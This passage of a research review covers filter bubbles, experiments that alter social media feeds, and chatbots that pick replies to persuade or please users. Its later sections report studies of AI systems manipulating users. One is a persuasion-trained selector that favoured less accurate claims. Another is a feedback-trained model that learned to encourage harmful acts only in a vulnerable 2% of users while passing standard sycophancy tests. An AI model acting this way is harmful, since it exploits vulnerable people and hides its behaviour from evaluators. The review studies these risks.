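### What people saw and clicked in search

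Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded what real people saw. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google results pages around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. It captured 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats:

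| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Search results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar news, and they diverged through their own choices. Age, other demographics and search terms largely explained the small difference in results. These findings fit selective exposure much better than a filter bubble. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) is also evidence against a filter bubble, since news sites' visitors from Google were more politically mixed than their visitors from other routes.

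Individuals can see a narrow range of views even when the gaps between groups are small. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* reports that in Europe and the United States, the average participant generally got more than 75% of their online political news from a single political camp. Television may isolate more people than the internet. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 17% of Americans were politically segregated through television and about 4% online.

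### Why bots and real users give different answers

Most bots that researchers use to study recommendations follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the next video, while people ignore most of what a platform recommends. A bot's feed can therefore show what the algorithm would recommend to someone who always followed its suggestions, which no real viewer does. Some researchers also train bots on far more extreme material than any real person watches. Records of real users, by contrast, usually contain only what people clicked, so a platform could have offered much narrower or more extreme content than the records show.

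Many bot studies do not test personal selection. A *Systematic review* of research on YouTube and problematic content found that most studies ignored the user's history, and many followed random chains of recommendations. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots visited YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign in a browser without cookies and watched five videos each. That design can show what YouTube offers a new visitor, but it can hardly reveal a filter bubble, which needs time and a profile to form. Platforms also change, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from bots there are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

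Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies and counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 that found little or no support. The review uses "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well. But the 76 supporting studies mostly show that like-minded people cluster on social media, which could happen without any algorithm. Studies of the content people see across all their media tend to find much less isolation. The count is therefore weak evidence about how often personal selection narrows exposure.

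Evidence from YouTube and Google also carries over only partly to selectors. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content, and Google's results barely varied with people's politics. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of real users' data in which 30% to 50% of TikTok videos were personalised. A profile-based selector uses the profile to choose every answer, and nothing in the basic design limits how strongly it personalises them. Narrowing on these platforms may have been low because companies limited personalisation, and a new product need not have the same limits.

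### Putting a language model in charge of the ranking

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such restraint is missing. The study used 9,848 viewing sessions based on the histories of 97 Americans. Each session contained ten videos, at least partly political or social, that a person had watched and the 30 videos that YouTube then recommended to a bot with the same history. Three language models reordered the 30 videos, with instructions to match the person's viewing. The main analysis covers right-leaning sessions because there were too few left-leaning ones.

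YouTube ranked a video that shared the viewer's political lean above one that did not 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The language models did so 59% to 71% of the time, even though their instructions did not mention politics. Their top ten videos were also less varied, with entropy 0.17 to 0.26 lower than YouTube's 1.51.

Ranking the videos by text similarity alone, without instructions, produced a comparable effect, so even a small, simple selector can narrow what someone sees. If it favours items similar to what the user has read before, it will tend to pick up the political slant of that material along with the topic. In sessions built so that every video covered the same topic, the rankings still generally favoured the viewer's side.

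GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved extreme and conspiratorial videos up the list, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Sol also refused 590 of 600 explicit requests to favour partisan content, so its built-in safeguards may explain the difference. A small selector trained only on one company's click data would have no such safeguards unless somebody added them.

The experiment measured what the models would have offered, but no viewer saw the new rankings, so it can't show what people would have watched. A selector might narrow exposure more than these figures suggest, because a YouTube viewer can scroll past the top video to the other 29, while a chatbot user normally sees only one candidate.

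### Narrower advice from chatbots

Narrowing can also happen inside a single answer. PRISK, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes a test of how many useful suggestions a chatbot leaves out once it has information about the user. The team combined 50 invented personas with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the suggestions from all the answers, about 20 in total, and marked the ones that would be useful to each persona. The score is the share of these that a chatbot mentioned:

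`useful-item recall = useful suggestions in the answer / all suggestions useful to this persona`

Measuring the share of useful suggestions a chatbot mentions is fairer than counting all its suggestions, since a vegetarian loses nothing when it leaves out steak recipes. On average, the 13 models mentioned 81% of the useful suggestions without user information, 55% with retrieved memories of past conversations, 43% with a profile, and 40% with both. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health.

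The size of the drop is uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis in the same paper, a profile lowered recall by only 5.5 percentage points and memories lowered it by 2.5, and the paper does not explain the difference. Human annotators agreed with the language model's list of useful suggestions 84% of the time. The measure also gives no credit for depth, though an answer that covers three options in depth might serve someone better than one that lists ten.

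The self-check that partly reduced sycophancy helped only slightly here. Recall for GPT-5.4-mini rose from 39% to 45%, still about half of what it scored without user information.

Answers can also lose variety during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people read static arguments on a controversial topic or debate it with an ordinary or a personalised chatbot. The participants barely changed their minds, but the chatbots moved towards the participants' positions, and more so when personalised. People whose chatbot disagreed with them at first therefore met less opposition by the end. Users can add to the effect by asking one-sided questions. Wang and colleagues cite a study with human participants by Sharma and colleagues (2024) as evidence that personalised language models increase selective exposure.

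In all of these studies, the generator received the user information. A selector would instead choose among answers that each contain some of the useful suggestions, and could favour the broadest answer as easily as the narrowest.

### Whether a pool written for one user can narrow further than a catalogue

A recommender system like YouTube's can only show what somebody has already made. Its catalogue was built for many people, so a user with very specific views will eventually run out of videos that match them. A generative model can keep writing new text for that one user, and it can combine the user's politics, favourite hobby and sense of humour in a way no existing item does. On this argument, a chatbot user's filter bubble could be much narrower than any on YouTube.

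When the selector has the user's profile but the model generating the candidates does not, the selector has far less material suited to an unusual taste than a video recommender does. If one item in 1,000 suits that taste, a catalogue of a million videos contains 1,000 of them, enough for months of viewing. A pool of eight candidates contains a suitable answer in fewer than 1% of requests, so the selector has to show the user mostly ordinary answers.

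That protection disappears once the profile is also in the generator's prompt. Suppose the prompt raises the share of encouraging answers for the share-trading user from one in eight to one in four. With eight candidates, a selector that always favours encouragement then finds an encouraging answer 90% of the time, up from 66%. The chance that five answers in a row encourage trading rises from about 12% to 59%. Adding a selector to a chatbot with memory would create this combination of prompt and selector, although nobody appears to have measured its effect on variety.

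The rejected candidates are also harder to reach than unrecommended videos. A YouTube viewer can search the catalogue, or borrow a friend's phone and see a different homepage. A chatbot soon discards its unused candidates, and the user has no way to look them up. If the user asks again, the chatbot generates new candidates, but the same selector chooses among them.

### Exploration, diversity requirements and their cost

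Most remedies for filter bubbles add variety to what the system shows, according to the overview in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025). The simplest remedy is exploration. In the investing example, a selector that has settled on funds pleases the user 80% of the time if it stops exploring and 78% of the time if it still explores in one round out of five. A selector stuck on shares pleases the user only 60% of the time, so exploration here gives up 2 percentage points to protect against a loss of 20. Exploration is riskier when some candidates are harmful, so an operator would need to restrict random choices to answers that have passed a quality check.

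A diversity requirement makes the system show different kinds of answer on purpose, which lowers the average score more for users who strongly prefer one kind. For the first share-trading user, showing the best cautious answer (0.64) instead of the encouraging one (0.71) in a fifth of cases lowers the average score by 0.014, or 2%. For the second user, whose scores were 0.68 for caution and 0.22 for encouragement, showing the encouraging answer in a fifth of cases lowers it by 0.092, or 14%. The rule lowers scores most for the people who see the narrowest range of answers, and a company that watches its satisfaction figures will be tempted to relax it for them first.

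The second user, who has a mortgage and two children, would also regularly see responses encouraging them to quit their job and trade shares. Variety for its own sake is a poor goal, so an operator has to decide which differences are worth preserving, and that decision depends on values as much as on technical considerations.

Ghasemian and colleagues measured how much relevance is lost under such a requirement. They told the language models to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move extreme or conspiratorial videos down the list. Compared with the purely personal ranking, variety rose and extreme videos dropped sharply in all three models. The rankings lost most of their earlier gains in matching what people went on to watch, but they still did at least as well as YouTube's own order. The instruction reversed the narrowing, but variety only returned to about YouTube's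 level. Relevance is only a stand-in for satisfaction, which the researchers did not ask participants about.

A chatbot can include several points of view in one answer, an option that a video site lacks. The selector could add a small bonus to a candidate's score for each useful suggestion or serious counterargument it covers. The first share-trading user might then see an answer that takes the plan seriously and also sets out the case for keeping the job. Broad answers tend to be longer, and voters on Arena usually prefer longer answers, so the bonus might reduce approval only slightly. The selector would need a reliable way to recognise useful suggestions, or it would end up rewarding length.

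## Whether personalised feeds change what people believe

A personalised feed may narrow what people see without changing what they think, because people who see one-sided material may have held one-sided views already. To test whether feeds change views, researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare their views with those of users whose feeds stayed the same.

These experiments measure several outcomes, including issue attitudes, which are opinions on matters such as the minimum wage. Another is hostility to opponents, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Some experiments also test knowledge of the news, or record behaviour such as whom people follow and how long they stay on a site.

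Social media can affect people's political knowledge and well-being differently. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Participants felt better without it but knew less about politics. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people felt worse about their political opponents straight after reading engagement-ranked tweets, but the audit could not show whether the feeling lasted.

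Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. A change of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram, and replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some of them. These participants used the platforms less and saw different content, but their issue attitudes, hostility to opponents and political knowledge did not change detectably. The samples were large enough to detect a change in hostility of about 0.032 standard deviations.

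*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the filter-bubble argument more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. In the treatment group's feeds, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that it estimated to share the user's politics. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources with opposing politics made up 27.9%, compared with 20.7% in the control group, and posts from politically mixed sources accounted for the rest of the difference.

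Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts and found no detectable change in any of the eight main attitude measures, including hostility, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup comparisons, so there was no sign of a susceptible minority. The treatment group partly counteracted the change by reacting to the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate than the control group did.

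Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, because they thought it unethical to increase it. They warn that an increase might raise polarisation more than a reduction lowers it. A selector that narrows what a user sees would increase like-minded content, which they did not test.

Another experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants' news knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations, but their political attitudes again did not measurably change.

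### The dispute over timing

The ranked feed used as the comparison for the chronological one changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during this period to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Courthouse News quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, as saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

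Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of this difference. Using other Facebook data, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

The emergency changes probably do not explain the whole difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. Even if they caused the entire 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

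How this affects the results on attitudes is harder to judge. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed used for comparison was unusually cautious, and Facebook's ordinary ranking might have affected people more. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups used the ranked feed.

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that real-world experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. More recent studies have avoided this need by using imitation websites, browser extensions and payments to users, but platforms can still change their ranking without notice.

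### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

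The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Opinions hardly moved, except in one of the minimum-wage experiments. There, the recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05 points.

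The assigned opening video had a clearer effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one, but only if slanted recommendations followed. In the fourth experiment, where participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, moderates again moved towards the side they watched. Sequences that grew more extreme had no greater effect than sequences that stayed at the same level.

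These results cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing. The recommendations also weren't based on each person's viewing history, so the experiments tested slant rather than personalisation. Liu and colleagues cite a longitudinal experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led users to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes.

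### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested a real platform in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, assigning the feed at random. The final sample was 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The experiment therefore switched the ranking on for some people and off for others, with these effects in standard deviations:

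| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to opponents | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except partisanship and hostility, but switching it off had none. For example, 25.2% of people who moved to the ranked feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

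Opinions shifted towards conservative positions because of what X's ranking favoured at the time. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Another platform's ranking might push people in a different direction, or not at all.

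Gauthier and colleagues use changes in whom people follow to explain why switching the ranked feed on and switching it off have different effects. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If these users turn the ranking off, they still see posts from the accounts they started following.

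If this explanation is right, leaving a platform should have more effect than turning off its ranking, because people also lose the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But about half of that reduction came from changes in the news people said they had seen rather than in their opinions, and the measures of hostility did not change significantly.

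Selection could also explain why switching the ranked feed on had a different effect from switching it off. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who had chosen the chronological one may react differently to ranked content. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference, but unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, might explain it. Many people on the chronological feed had presumably used the default feed at some point, so the experiment does not cleanly test first exposure to ranked content. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference, because about three times as many people took part in the test of switching off as in the test of switching on.

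Opinions on Ukraine changed, but hostility to the other party did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that this is because opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Some changes to a feed affect how hostile people feel towards the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts down the feed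 for one group of users and added more of them for another, and each group had its own control group. The changes began after three days of normal use and lasted seven days.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Users who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates. Anger and sadness also changed by around 4 to 5 points out of 100 while users were reading the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

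About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey was the day after the experiment, too soon to show whether the change in warmth lasted.

A larger and longer experiment found a similar but small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, news from credible sources or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees.

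Two of the five feeds had significant effects on their own. Promoting constructive posts while moving toxic ones down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. None of the feeds improved people's knowledge of the news, including the one that added news, and support for partisan violence did not change. Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, so people may like a feed less even if it makes them less hostile.

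Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the final survey drew only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which makes a biased result less likely. The researchers could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and this probably made the effects smaller.

### Why the results differ

Effect sizes account for some of the disagreement. Stray and colleagues found that hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of 0.032 or more, so it could have missed one this small. Its null result therefore does not contradict the later finding.

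The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues moved down posts from like-minded sources regardless of topic, and only about 7% of what a typical user saw was political. The treatment removed little more than one uncivil post a day. On X, Piccardi and colleagues selected people whose feeds contained politics and targeted hostile posts directly. Their participants saw 158 posts a day on average, about 17 of them hostile, and the treatment removed roughly 15 of those. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but the change on X was clearly much larger.

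This suggests that the tone of political content may affect hostility more than the side it comes from does. A filter bubble of friendly posts from a user's own side might do little to make them dislike the other side, and might do less than a politically mixed feed full of insults.

Another possible reason is that the treatments were too short. They lasted between 23 minutes and six months, whereas many participants had spent years on ranked feeds. If ranking has already influenced a person's opinions and the accounts they follow, a few months without it may not undo the effect. The evidence from X supports this explanation, but Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long before.

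Finally, experiments that assign individuals at random cannot detect effects that reach everyone on a platform. Suppose that ranking makes each user 1 degree more hostile through the posts it selects. Suppose it also makes everyone another 4 degrees more hostile, because politicians and commentators write angrier posts to rank higher. Users with a chronological feed would still read the angrier posts, so an experiment would find:

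`measured effect = (1 + 4) − 4 = 1 degree`

In an invented example, ending ranking for everyone eventually reduces hostility by 5 degrees. Milli and colleagues object that the chronological-feed experiment could miss this kind of platform-wide effect. Stray and colleagues likewise expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than their experiment did.

Nobody has measured this hidden part, and simulations can only partly fill the gap. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed on a whole network. In the model, users engage less on average and spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they follow. But the modelled feed shows users only accounts they have already reposted, so the model leaves out new follows like those on X.

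Social media is unlikely to explain most of the rise in political hostility. In the United States, hostility between the parties was growing for decades before social media existed. Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

### From a feed to a single answer

No published field experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot's selector changes its users' beliefs. The feed experiments are the closest evidence, but a selector differs from a feed in several ways that could make its effect larger or smaller:

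| How a selector differs | Likely change in the effect on beliefs |
|---|---|
| The user sees one answer instead of many posts | Larger, because no other posts dilute it |
| The generator writes the text for this user's question | Larger, if the answer argues for one side |
| The user sees no alternatives | Larger, because the user cannot compare answers or skip to another |
| The user decides what to ask about | Smaller for politics, larger for questions the user has not settled |
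| There are no accounts to follow | Smaller, unless a stored profile has the same effect |
| No outside writers compete for a place in the ranking | Smaller across society, and easier to measure |

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people could not choose the opening video, so it is roughly comparable to a single answer from an AI system. It influenced moderates more clearly than the slant of the later recommendations did. However, the opening videos took opposite sides, while the slanted and balanced recommendations differed by only one video in four. The opening video also had no clear effect when balanced recommendations followed. One answer may therefore matter less than a series of answers on the same side, which a selector can produce because it chooses every reply.

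Text written for a user has an advantage over a feed post because it can address that person's circumstances and doubts. In the share-trading example, an encouraging answer could mention the user's savings and experience with options. The same flexibility could weaken the effect on the user's beliefs if the selector favours answers that set out both sides.

When a system shows only one answer, users can't avoid opposing views by choosing among alternatives, as they normally do. On the imitation YouTube, participants chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. Liu and colleagues note that free choice tends to reduce persuasion, because people avoid the opposing views that might persuade them. A selector could show someone an opposing answer that they would have skipped in a feed. A selector trained to please users would more often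 choose an answer they already agree with, which can make them surer of their view but cannot change it.

The selector's influence also depends on what users ask about. It has little chance to influence the politics of someone who never discusses politics with a chatbot. But the results from X suggest that opinions on particular issues move more easily than party loyalties. Someone undecided about quitting a job may be easier to influence than a committed voter, and may act on the answer the same week.

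A chatbot's user profile could preserve the effects of past selection, much as a list of followed accounts does on social media. Suppose the selector shows encouraging answers about trading, the user responds well, and the system records an interest in risky investments. If the operator later switches the selector off but leaves the profile in the generator's prompt, the generator will still write more encouraging answers than it would without the profile.

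An operator testing a selector would therefore do better to give some new users the selector and others a randomly chosen candidate, then ask both groups about their opinions several months later. Switching the selector off for existing users could show no change even if it had influenced them earlier, as happened with the ranking on X. Comparing individuals would miss less of the total effect than it does on a social network, because chatbot users do not read one another's answers.

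## Persuading users and singling out the susceptible ones

Facebook and X built their ranked feeds to hold attention, so any effect on opinions was a by-product. A developer could instead train a selector to change opinions, by scoring each candidate on how much it will shift the user's opinion. One large experiment has tested such a selector on people. A selector trained only on approval could also influence its users, and might have the most influence on those least able to resist.

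### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement, for instance by inventing a deadline or hiding an important fact. Exploiting a vulnerability means harming someone by taking advantage of a condition that makes them easier to influence than most people, such as debt, grief or dependence on the chatbot. Philosophers disagree about where to draw these lines, and a single answer can mix all three.

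Suppose a third user asks the share-trading chatbot whether to quit their job. This user has traded options for years, but the profile also records overdue rent, messages at three in the morning and a habit of doing what the chatbot suggests. The selector picks an encouraging answer whose statements are all true. The answer discusses the user's experience and describes a trader who cleared their debts in a year, but leaves out how often such traders lose money.

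With a human adviser, most people would ask what the adviser intended. A selector has no intentions, so the useful question is which features of the answer and the profile produced the high score. The operator can find out by scoring the same pool again with one thing changed:

- If the encouraging answer still wins after the operator adds a sentence about losses and deletes the rent arrears and the habit of compliance, the choice rests on the user's experience. This is closest to persuasion.
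- If the added sentence makes the answer lose, it won because it hid the risk, which points to manipulation.
- If deleting the arrears and the habit of compliance makes the cautious answer win, the selector was responding to the user's weak position, which points to exploitation.

These tests show what the selector responds to, but not whether the result is harmful. For example, a selector might respond to the same arrears by choosing a more forceful warning. Persuasion can also do good. In a study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

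### A selector trained to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) comes closest to a direct human test. In three survey experiments, a total of 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns and rated the position again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about other subjects, such as cats or dogs.

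The selector was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a conversation would change the person's opinion. At each turn the generator wrote 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the participant saw the reply with the highest predicted effect. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the chatbot's position, in points relative to the control group:

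| Generator | Without selector | With selector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The selector added an average of 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 for the two open-source Llama models, an increase of about a third. It made the smaller Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, which were among the most capable of their time, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The four commercial models in the table come from the experiment with 20 candidates. In the experiment with 12, the selector made no detectable difference to commercial models.

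Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidates were too alike to give the selector much choice. Every candidate in a pool also followed the same assigned strategy, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, so the selector could not choose between strategies. A product with more varied pools might gain more from selection. But this selector was a large model, and a selector with a few million parameters might predict persuasion less well.

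The team also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this produced no significant gain. Predicting which reply would be most persuasive was therefore more effective than imitating past conversations.

Part of the selector's effect came from favouring replies with more facts. For the Llama models, it added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. Comparisons between strategies suggest that each extra claim moves opinions by about 0.30 points. By this rough estimate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, leaving most of it unexplained.

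Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The declines for commercial models, 1.2 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, were too small to distinguish from chance. The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. A selector trained on persuasion may therefore choose inaccurate outputs because its score does not penalize errors.

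A month after talking to GPT-4o without a selector, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change in opinion. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more, so a selector in a chatbot may have more influence than one that picks advertisements.

However, the participants were paid, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. Whether to quit a job is different, because the user raises the question and wants an answer.

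### What personal data added

The same experiments tested whether personal data made the chatbots more persuasive. The data included participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some experiments also their age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Using these data added 0.43 points on average across all methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

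Separate estimates show what the data added with and without the selector, again in points:

| Generator | Data added, no selector | Data added, with selector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models | +0.25 | +0.89 |
| Llama models fine-tuned to persuade | +0.02 | +0.94 |
| Commercial models, 12 candidates | −0.20 | +0.78 |
| Commercial models, 20 candidates | +0.77 | +0.35 |

For the Llama models, both estimates with a selector are statistically significant and neither estimate without one is. Combining the two rows gives a gain from personal data of about 0.9 points with the selector and 0.2 without it, but the difference between those gains narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The commercial models show no such pattern. It is unclear whether the generator also received the personal data, so the 0.9 points may not come from personalised selection alone.

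Personal data can help a persuader only if different arguments work on different people. The most it can add is:

`gain = average of each user's largest effect − largest average effect of one argument`

Suppose one argument moves half of users by 10 points and the other half by 8, and a second argument does the reverse. Either argument alone moves people by 9 points on average, and choosing the right one for each user moves them by 10, so perfect personal data adds one point. If the first argument works best on everyone, the data adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small average gain of 0.43 points as evidence that people respond to political arguments in broadly similar ways. But the same average could also come from moving 2% of people by an extra 21.5 points and the rest by nothing extra.

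Other studies have reported larger effects of personalisation. In the best known, a trial by Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person in a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Some opponents knew the participant's basic demographic details. When GPT-4 had these details and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. News reports often give this result as an 81% increase in odds, because 0.644 / 0.356 is 1.81.

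Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two results use different comparisons. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters, whereas the 0.43 points compare a chatbot with personal data to the same chatbot without it. In the trial, GPT-4 without the personal data had no statistically clear advantage over people, but this doesn't establish that the data made the difference. The trial was also much smaller, and its confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26% to 161%. The larger study is the better guide to the value of a profile, at least for British politics.

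A profile may also add little because people reveal so much in conversation. A chatbot can adapt to someone's stated reasons without a profile, whereas an advertisement has to rely on one. Some kinds of tailoring may even reduce persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade*, an experiment on everyday tasks, found that adapting answers to users' backgrounds made them less persuasive, and that adding a warm tone restored their persuasiveness.

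### Learning to treat a small minority differently

An effect that is small on average can still be serious if it is concentrated in a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. A second language model simulated the users and rated the replies. Training made highly rated kinds of reply more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely, and the cycle repeated.

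In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as violence or drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so in a version where the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

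People's choices generally reward models for agreeing with them, but this model went further and gave different advice to people with the same problem, depending on which reply each person would reward. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

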